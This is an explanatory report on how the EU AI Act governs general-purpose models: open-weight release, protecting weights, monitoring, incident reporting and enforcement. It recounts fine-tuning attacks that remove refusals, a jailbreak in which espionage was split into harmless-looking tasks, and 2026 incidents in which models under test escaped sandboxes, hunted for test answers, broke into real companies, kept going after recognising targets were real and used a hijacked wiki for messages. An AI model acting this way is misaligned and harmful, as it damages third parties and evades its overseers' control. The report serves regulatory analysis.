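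The attack's ten thousand adjustments took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $136 at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can defeat a cheap attack, but not whether it would stop a group with a hundred times that budget. None of the defences withstood an attack that combined retraining with a passage containing the answer. The models were also small, and the test questions measured knowledge related to biological weapons, not the ability to make them.

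Filtering has had mixed results elsewhere. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found one form of it ineffective for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. They conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science, and less well for narrow topics or general behaviour such as toxicity. Methods that try to erase knowledge after training are weaker still. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), even the best withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. *DETER* (2026) examines whether developers can also use the filtered-out data to make a model harder to retrain on the dangerous subject.

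For the developer of an open-weight model, the most useful test is to attack the model in this way before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI did so with gpt-oss and reported that the hostile versions did not reach OpenAI's high capability thresholds. The report also warns that the robustness of such safeguards remains hard to evaluate. Still, this approach fits the Code's standard well, because the Code names fine-tuning attacks and makes the release method part of the assessment. A provider that plans to publish weights should judge the risk as if the model's refusals had already been removed. If that risk is unacceptable, no safeguard available today is likely to make publication acceptable.

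### The case for and against open release

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the benefits of openness. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote it with Z.AI, which develops open-weight models and so has an interest in the question. Outside researchers can inspect an open model and check its maker's claims. A hospital can run it without sending patient data to another company, and developers can adapt it to languages that large providers neglect. Security teams can use it on their own networks without a provider's permission, which matters more now that closed models block so much of their work. Open weights also reduce dependence on a few companies and countries.

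*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting open weights misses the real weakness, because the same retraining attack worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Closing the weights does not solve the problem by itself. But a company that runs a fine-tuning service can inspect the training examples, refuse the job or shut the service down, which nobody can do for a copy of a model on someone else's computer.

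The strongest reason for caution remains that nobody can recall published weights. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, and people were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

Tse and colleagues argue that the risk from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, since running and retraining them takes expertise and a lot of computing. But the barrier to running them, at least, is lower than this suggests. At two bytes per parameter, the 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples takes up 400 gigabytes. Five 80-gigabyte chips have just enough memory to hold it, and anyone can rent such chips by the hour. Once one skilled person has removed the safeguards,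 others can download the modified model.

One intermediate option is for a developer to offer a model through its own servers first, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights later if the evidence is reassuring. The Code gives delayed publication as an example of a safeguard. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) urges developers to build protections into the model itself, but acknowledges that the methods are at an early stage. Tse and colleagues recommend setting stricter capability limits before an open release. This seems right, because most open-weight models don't come near those limits, so the extra caution would affect only the few whose release could do serious and lasting damage.

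### Protecting weights from theft

All the safeguards on a hosted model depend on keeping its weights secret. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without classifiers or account checks, and the provider may not know. This is why the duties in Article 55 include cybersecurity.

Under the Code, each signatory defines a security goal that names the attackers its measures should stop. These attackers must include insiders and outside groups that do not work for a state. The Code describes an outside group with about the skill of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The group already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but starts with no access to the company.

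That describes a capable criminal group, but one far less capable than a major intelligence service. A provider must plan for attacks by states only if it should expect them. A provider whose model can find unknown flaws in critical systems would struggle to argue that no state would want a copy.

| Danger | Main protections in the Code |
|---|---|
| Someone copies stored weights | A register of every copy, strong encryption, and alerts if anyone copies weights to an unmanaged device |
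| Someone takes weights while the model is running | Decryption only in temporary memory, hardware that shields data during use, and restricted entry to data centres |
| An attacker gets in through internal software | A list of authorised people and programs, checked at least every six months, and limits on how fast data can leave |
| An employee or contractor steals weights | Background checks, training in spotting insider threats, and periodic integrity tests |
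| A model copies itself out | Isolated environments that restrict what the model can reach |

Limits on outgoing data work well against the theft of model weights because the weights are large. Suppose a provider's servers can send out only 10 gigabytes a day. Copying a 400-gigabyte model would take 40 days, giving the security team many chances to notice. A thief could cut this to 10 days by compressing the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality.

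Signatories must also check that the protections work by attacking their own networks, paying outsiders who report flaws, and monitoring for intruders. They need regular outside reviews if they lack the expertise themselves. A provider can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, but must justify the change in its Model Report. It can introduce the protections in stages as a model becomes more capable. The commitment ends when the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

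The Code exempts a model if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model, because a thief would gain little by stealing something worse than what anyone can download. The exemption also spares providers the expense of guarding obsolete models. As open-weight models improve, it covers more models. If open-weight models trailed the best closed models by six months, a provider could stop applying the Code's protections to a leading model about six months after finishing it.

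The comparison is also difficult because the Code does not specify which capabilities count. A closed model may be weaker overall than an open one but better at hacking, or better at virology because its developer did not filter the training data. The Act itself contains no such exemption, so the AI Office could disagree with a provider that relies on a general benchmark score. A provider would be safer comparing the two models on each of the four compulsory risks before relaxing the protection of the weights.

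## Monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents

Tests before release can't reveal everything people will do with a model, and some safeguards fail only after thousands of people have tried to get around them. Signatories of the European Commission's Code of Practice must therefore monitor each model with systemic risk from the day they place it on the market until they retire it. They use what they learn to check whether the risk is still acceptable and whether the Model Report needs updating.

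### How providers watch for misuse

The Code lists eleven examples of monitoring methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties and searches of public forums and known malware. Signatories must take the list into account but can choose among the methods. Those that sell products built on their own model must also monitor the model inside those products. OpenAI, for example, can't monitor only business customers' use of its models and leave out ChatGPT.

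A provider that hosts its model can learn most from the conversations themselves. Classifiers flag individual exchanges, but some misuse becomes visible only across many accounts, and having staff read conversations in bulk would expose users' private lives. Anthropic described one way round this problem in December 2024, in a system called Clio:

1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other personal details.
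2. Software groups similar summaries together.
3. A model writes a title and a short description for each group.
4. The system discards groups that are too small, and a further check looks for personal details that remain. Staff see only the descriptions.

Anthropic used this system to find a network of accounts that were mass-producing text to manipulate search rankings, although no single conversation looked like a violation. The method is much worse at finding one dangerous person. Suppose a provider shows its staff only groups with at least 1,000 conversations from at least 100 accounts. Staff would see a spam network of 300 accounts with 20 conversations each, or 6,000 in total, but not one person who asks 40 questions about enhancing a virus. Raising these minimums protects privacy better but hides more small-scale misuse, so a provider still needs classifiers and account histories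 to find rare but serious threats.

Other people can notice misuse that is not apparent from a model provider's logs. A downstream provider knows what its product is for and may notice that a customer is using it to harass people, while the model provider sees only a series of ordinary requests. Under the Code, signatories must tell downstream providers, users and others how to report serious incidents to the signatory or to the authorities. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses, help providers find jailbreaks but reveal little about how often criminals use them.

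The developer of an open-weight model has no usage logs, so it depends almost entirely on outside sources. It can search software repositories, malware collections and forums for signs of its model, and read research papers and press reports. These sources are a poor substitute for logs because people who misuse a model privately leave few public traces.

Several large providers also publish threat reports, which describe misuse they have found and stopped. These reports help other companies recognise the same methods. They are also partly advertising, because they describe the provider's successes and leave out the misuse it missed.

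### A spying campaign run with Claude

Anthropic described the best-known case in a report published in November 2025. In mid-September, the company noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming agent. It attributed the activity with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group that was trying to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a few cases.

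The operators had told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests, and had split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. Over ten days, Anthropic investigated, closed accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with authorities it did not name. It then improved its classifiers to catch similar activity.

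Outsiders could verify very little of this. Anthropic did not name the victims or publish the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other companies would need to search their own systems for the same attackers. Security researchers complained about the omission, and China denied involvement. The estimate of how much the model did also rests on Anthropic's word, though the company volunteered that Claude had often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details that did not work, which made the attack look less impressive.

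A provider can give a regulator details in a confidential report that it has good reason to keep out of a public one, such as victims' names or information that could warn attackers who are still active. The regulator can also ask for the logs.

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55(1)(c) of the Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The definition in Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) reproduces, covers any "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that causes one of these harms, even indirectly:

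- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems, but Article 55 places the duty to report on providers of models. Suppose a hospital's scheduling tool, built on a general-purpose model, fails and a patient dies. The tool's seller knows what happened, but the model's provider may have a duty to report without knowing about the case. The Code of Practice therefore bases reporting on whether the signatory's model was involved, directly or indirectly, and starts the deadline when the signatory becomes aware of that involvement.

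A second difficulty is that the Code sets a deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", which includes theft of a model's weights, but the Act's definition of a serious incident has no such category. A break-in meets that definition only if it leads to one of the listed harms, for instance by damaging property or by exposing personal data in breach of fundamental rights. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over competing ones. A signatory could therefore argue that it need not report a break-in that caused none of these harms, despite the deadline. The drafters probably considered serious breaches likely to cause a listed harm, but the text leaves room for dispute.

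Providers of high-risk AI systems have a separate reporting duty under Article 73. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gave August 2026 as its starting date. The July amendments have since postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so the duty will probably have little effect before December 2027. DLA Piper notes that industry has criticised many terms in the shared definition as vague. The Commission published a separate reporting template for models in November 2025.

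### Deadlines for signatories

The Act requires serious incidents to be reported "without undue delay" but sets no specific deadline. The Code sets deadlines for its signatories, counted from the day they become aware of their model's involvement. They count as aware once they reasonably suspect that the model caused the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
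| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Providers have more time to report a death than a cyberattack, probably because authorities can still limit the damage from an attack in progress, whereas establishing whether a chatbot contributed to a death may require medical records and interviews.

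The first report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence that it was involved, and what the signatory has done or recommends. The signatory can mark details as not yet known, so it can report before its investigation ends. Anthropic's investigation of the spying campaign took ten days, twice the five days the Code allows for a first report on a serious breach.

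The signatory must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An incident is resolved when the signatory has repaired the harm where possible and dealt with the related risks. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause, including any safeguards that failed, and describes related patterns from monitoring, such as near misses. Signatories must keep the records for at least five years. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, because companies would otherwise have a reason to delay until their lawyers had settled who was to blame.

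Signatories do not have to file a separate report for a near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. They may still have to review their Framework if the near miss shows that a model's risks are probably unacceptable.

### How models under test reached real systems in 2026

The incidents that have tested these rules most were not misuse by customers. They came from the developers' own tests and training runs.

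On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well several models could attack software, with their refusals reduced and its usual classifiers off. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, a released product, and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models got out through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages. They then looked for the answers to the test, inferred that Hugging Face might have them, and got into its production database using stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws.

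Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. OpenAI says its own security team also noticed unusual activity. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had already raised an alarm on 27 June, when agents were using an improvised message board to move through OpenAI's network. Staff on duty wrongly decided that they did not need to stop the test, so the monitoring failed despite the alarm.

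The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found six where Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. The models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but the connection was open after a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the environment.

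In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Its written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the system as real, but this did not make it stop. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a third organisation's application, then stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

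Anthropic at first considered these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It changed its emphasis in September with *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers a fourth incident and judges the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. That judgement seems fairer, at least for Opus 4.7, because a wrong instruction does not explain why it continued after recognising that the system was real.

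Occasional checks are also not enough to find incidents this rare. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had read 1,000 transcripts at random, it would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. In July, it could find incidents from April because it had kept all the transcripts and searched them for a specific problem.

Google followed on 18 September, disclosing that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, as Soares reports. The model had found information online and guessed login details that it treated as part of the exercise.

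### RubyGems and the missing report

Another case became public only because outsiders investigated it. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that three researchers concluded that OpenAI agents had uploaded more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language, on 11 and 12 May. RubyGems closed registration for new users for four days and removed more than 500 malicious packages. The researchers also found that the agents had run code on documentation servers and tried to steal users' access keys.

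The evidence for OpenAI's role was circumstantial at first. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, and the agents fetched many of the same files as agents in an earlier incident. RubyGems could not tell who had written the packages. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents were involved, but told the news agency AFP that they had used the site only to reach the internet for "harmless tasks" and to collect public information (The Brussels Times, *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*, 2026). Many packages did collect public data, such as the meeting calendars of London councils. The most serious allegation, that the agents tried to exploit security flaws, remains disputed because OpenAI has not been able to confirm it.

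On 18 September, a European Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report about RubyGems, although the company was in contact with the AI Office. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* presents this as a failure to meet the Act's requirements, but adds that the law does not make clear how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported. OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in, which was plainly worse.

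OpenAI can argue that the RubyGems incident was not a serious breach. Registration reopened after four days, so the disruption was not irreversible, and a failed attempt to steal keys might count as a near miss. But the agents ran code on someone else's servers and forced a volunteer-supported service to shut out new users. If that was a serious breach, OpenAI was late even if it learned of the incident only from the researchers' report of 11 September, because the five days then ended on 16 September.

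News reports disagree about whether OpenAI reported a further incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says a Commission spokesperson confirmed by 7 September that a report had arrived. Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The spokesperson would not say when OpenAI had sent the report, so even if it existed, outsiders couldn't judge whether it was on time. A public register with the date, provider and type of each report would settle such questions without revealing anything useful to attackers.

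### The deadlines applied to Anthropic's cases

Anthropic published enough dates to work through an example. It began its review on Thursday 23 July, found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all its cyber tests that day. By 24 July it had identified all three incidents.

If the incidents were serious cybersecurity breaches, the first report was due by 29 July, or by 28 July if the first day's findings were already enough for a reasonable suspicion. Anthropic told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. Its public account does not mention a report to the AI Office, but Anthropic may still have made one. After a first report on 29 July, an update would have been due by 26 August. If Anthropic had resolved the incidents on 31 August, for example, the final report would have been due by 30 October.

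The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but that would not make a July report late, because the reporting period starts only when the provider learns of an incident. This is fair to a company that could not have known, but it also means that a company that never searches its transcripts has less to report than one that searches thoroughly. Anthropic's review created reporting obligations that the company would not otherwise have had, and the affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. The Code's duty to track relevant information before an incident happens partly corrects this, provided that the AI Office checks whether signatories look for incidents.

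### Does the Act cover a model that is not on the market?

These dates matter only if the duty applies. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the cases have raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models.

The case against coverage starts with Article 2(8), which excludes research and testing before release from the Act. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* argues that this exclusion applies to the break-in because the test was internal and the model unreleased, and that the reporting duty applies to providers of models already on the market. In Soares's article, Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, calls the Act "product legislation" because it is built around placing something on the market, a stage that a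 laboratory prototype has not reached. Lawyers cited by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, also consider testing outside the Act's scope.

The European Commission, by contrast, holds that the duties apply from the start of the large pre-training run. The Code supports this view, because its signatories recognise that they should manage risks during development as well as after release. But a voluntary promise can't extend the scope of a law, so the argument from the Code is stronger against OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed it, than against Meta, which didn't.

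The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, carried out to gather data. A court would have to stretch that definition to cover a test in which a model accidentally reached the internet, because OpenAI and Anthropic intended to run sealed simulations.

The Commission may not need to win this argument in the 2026 cases. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already for sale in Europe, so OpenAI had duties for at least one of the models involved. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, also considers the Hugging Face incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. Of the three models in Anthropic's July account, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 were available to customers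 by the time Anthropic discovered what they had done, while the third was purely internal.

Even an internal model may count as already on the market. The Commission treats everything built from one large pre-training run as a single model, so a prototype that shares its pre-training with a released product would be a version of that product. Outsiders can't tell from OpenAI's account whether this applies to its prototype. The case is harder when a model from a new pre-training run damages a real system before anyone outside the company has used it. If the provider later releases that model, it must take the incident into account in its risk assessment, and the AI Office will probably read about it in the Model Report. But the AI Office may never learn of the incident if the provider shelves the model, as OpenAI did with its prototype.

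The objectors seem to have the stronger argument in that hard case on the wording of Article 2(8), but the result is difficult to defend as policy. A company whose database an AI agent has copied suffers the same harm whether or not the agent's model is on sale, and the most capable models are usually still unreleased. Extending every duty to early research would burden laboratories heavily, but a duty only to report harm outside the laboratory would add little work. The legislators could add this reporting duty without deciding when the rest of Article 55 begins to apply.

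Other laws fill only part of the gap. A company that loses personal data in a break-in normally has to notify its data protection authority within 72 hours, but that duty falls on the victim, which may not know that it has been attacked. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, Gori notes, a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. He asks whether that argument should be enough, or whether the authorities should examine what the manufacturer did to prevent the loss.

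### Reporting laws in California and New York

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed laws that apply even to models that are not on the market. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026 to follow California's law more closely, allows 72 hours and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws cover only death or injury caused by stolen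 weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would probably be reportable only as deception, and exploiting a software flaw is not clearly deception. A developer could therefore have to report a break-in by a released model under EU law but not under SB 53, while a fatal accident with an unreleased model might be reportable only under SB 53.

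## How the Commission enforces the duties

Only the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, can enforce the Act against a provider that fails to report an incident or breaks another duty in Chapter V, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act* explains. It can start with an informal conversation and go as far as removing a model from the EU market.

### From dialogue to recall

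| Step | Legal basis | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | No specific article | Ask questions and discuss improvements | None |
| Request for information | Article 91 | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | A stated legal basis and purpose |
| Evaluation | Article 92 | Test the model, or appoint experts to do it | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate |
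| Required measures | Article 93 | Tell the provider to comply or to reduce a risk | For risk reduction, an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Article 93 | Limit or end the model's availability in the EU | The step must be necessary and appropriate |
| Fine | Article 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Preliminary findings and a chance to respond |

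The Commission does not have to take every step in order. It could fine a provider for a missing public summary without testing the model.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an undated FAQ, calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice". In these talks, AI Office staff and a provider discuss how the provider assesses and reduces systemic risks. Under the Act, the AI Office can also open a more formal "structured dialogue" before it demands access to a model or requires the provider to take measures.

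Under Article 91, the AI Office can demand technical documentation, Model Reports and other evidence of compliance from providers. A provider that needs more time has to ask before the deadline and give reasons.

**Evaluation.** The AI Office must consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out the detailed procedure. It entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers took effect, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) notes.

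Under these rules, the Commission can demand the same access that a provider's own employees have, including the weights, the source code and the servers that run the model. It can also set a minimum speed for that access, because a provider could otherwise technically comply with a connection too slow to use. At one answer a minute, the 3,000 failed attempts needed to show that an attack works no more than 0.1% of the time would take 50 hours.

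The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Otherwise the provider could read the test questions and train its next model on them. But without logs, the provider is less likely to notice if an evaluator misuses the access, which is a serious concern when the access includes the model's weights.

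The Commission can choose outside experts through a public call, a standing list or a tender, or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert had with model providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert. Automatic disqualification would exclude many of the organisations with recent experience of testing leading models. Providers can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

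**Measures.** The Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk. If the AI Office lacks the staff to evaluate a model, it can't order a new safeguard, although it can still seek a fine for a breach of Article 55. A provider can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with EU competition law, under which companies can settle an investigation by offering remedies.

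**Restriction, withdrawal and recall** are the most drastic measures. If the Commission ordered a provider to withdraw a hosted model, every downstream provider in the EU that relied on it would have to switch to another model or suspend its product, even if it had done nothing wrong. Withdrawing an open-weight model would not stop people from using copies they had already downloaded. A restriction, such as turning off one dangerous function for EU customers, would often be easier to justify.

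The procedural rules also let the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. Interim measures can prevent a model from reaching the market, although the Act does not require providers to get approval before release.

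A provider would probably challenge such an order in court. Article 101(6) lets the Commission adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine, and a ban on releasing a model looks like more than a procedural arrangement. The Commission could reply that it can already restrict a model under Article 93, and that this power would be useless in an emergency if the Commission had to complete a full investigation first.

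### How large a fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million.

| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |
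| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| €5 million | €150,000 | €15 million |

The maximum fine is much larger relative to turnover for small companies. It is 7.5% of annual turnover for the company with €200 million and three times annual turnover for the one with €5 million. The Commission must keep the actual fine proportionate, so the smallest company should never face a fine near €15 million. According to Freshfields, the calculation uses the turnover of the whole group. A small AI subsidiary of a large corporation could therefore face a very large fine. Christoph estimates that the maximum for Google's parent company, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion.

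The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Grounds include breaking a duty, ignoring a required measure, refusing access for an evaluation, and failing to answer a request for information or giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The current text of Article 101 sets the same maximum for all of these, 3% of turnover or €15 million, although Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access.

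A provider therefore can't lower the maximum fine by refusing to answer. This rule is important because the system relies heavily on what companies report about themselves. However, the Commission still has to discover when an answer is false, and it may not be able to do that from documents the same company wrote.

### The provider's rights of defence

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* shows that the draft rules had allowed only 14. The response can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes of evidence.

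Three weeks is still short for a dispute about how a model behaves, since a single test may take 20 business days. A provider that wants to answer with new experiments would need an extension or would have to start them before receiving the findings.

The provider can see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. It then gets every document the findings mention, with business secrets removed. A small number of outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, but they can't share it with the provider's staff. These limits protect competitors and evaluators who gave the Commission confidential material, but the engineers who know the model best may be unable to read some of the evidence about it.

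If the Commission finds no grounds for a decision, it must formally close the case. It can reopen the case if the provider has broken its commitments or supplied misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

A provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Commission has five years from the day an infringement ends to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. If an infringement ended on 1 March 2027 and the Commission requested information about it on 1 March 2030, the Commission would have until March 2035 to impose a fine, and further steps could extend this to March 2037. Time spent in court extends these deadlines. Providers should therefore keep their records for much longer than a model stays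 on sale.

### Complaints, whistleblowers and expert alerts

The AI Office can open a case on its own initiative, but it also relies on others to notice problems. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three channels for reporting them.

| Who can report | What they can report |
|---|---|
| Any person or organisation | Breaches by providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises |
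| People who work with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models | Possible breaches of the Act |
| Downstream providers | Breaches by the provider of the model they build on |

Downstream providers have the strongest position because Article 89(2) gives them a right to complain. If their complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear their views before it closes the case. They also have a direct reason to complain, for instance when a model's maker withholds information they need for their own compliance. But a small firm that depends on one model may hesitate to complain about its supplier.

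The public complaint tool covers AI systems but not the models they are built on. The regional newspaper from the earlier examples could use it to report a chatbot that the AI Office supervises. The newspaper has no dedicated channel to complain that a provider's public summary names no crawled domains, unless it also builds a product on that provider's model. It can still write to the AI Office, but without a complainant's procedural rights. The summary is meant to serve rightsholders, among others, so the Commission should let them use the tool for complaints about models too.

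Whistleblowers matter most for the safety duties, because outsiders rarely see internal tests. An employee may know that staff ignored an alarm or left a bad result out of a Model Report.

The Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a specific risk at EU level. An alert can prompt an evaluation of a model with systemic risk, even if the provider has answered every request for information, but the AI Office does not have to act on it. The panel first met shortly before enforcement began. Its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and its vice-chair is Nicolas Moës (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

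### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported two days later that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. The Commission confirmed the number on 1 September but did not name the companies. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*.

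*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, describes two parallel tracks. One covers the safety of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, later listed its subjects as security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The other covers copyright and transparency, and concentrates on companies that had stayed out of the voluntary talks or had not published summaries of their training data.

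The documents are titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler writes that they were less simple than the title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. The title may also mislead companies used to EU competition law, under which they do not risk a fine for leaving a "simple request" unanswered. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, failure to comply with a request is a ground for a fine.

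The Commission's tone sharpened after further reports about OpenAI's agents. On 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

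By 9 October, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the break-ins by their models during testing, as the German news report *KI-Angriffe* (2026) shows. The AI Office sent them because it considered the companies' voluntarily supplied documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. Uuk reports that it also asked, beyond the incidents themselves, about signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Much current safety testing depends on such monitoring.

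On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the report and the Commission's response that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission could then focus on what the companies did before the break-ins, but it would still have to overcome the Act's research exemption.

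As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had neither announced formal proceedings against any provider of a general-purpose model nor fined one. Four months is too short to conclude that it never will. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. At that pace, a case opened in January 2027 would lead to a fine around the start of 2029. By then, several newer generations of models will probably have replaced those involved in the incidents.

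### What signing the Code changes

The Commission starts from the Code when it supervises signatories, while companies that have not signed can expect more questions. Christoph argues that companies such as Meta will only have a real incentive to sign if the AI Office makes this difference visible.

The first requests do not clearly show such a difference. The Commission has not published who received them or what it asked, and the two companies that have attracted the most attention, OpenAI and Anthropic, both signed the whole Code. Signing should not protect a company after a serious incident, and evidently it does not.

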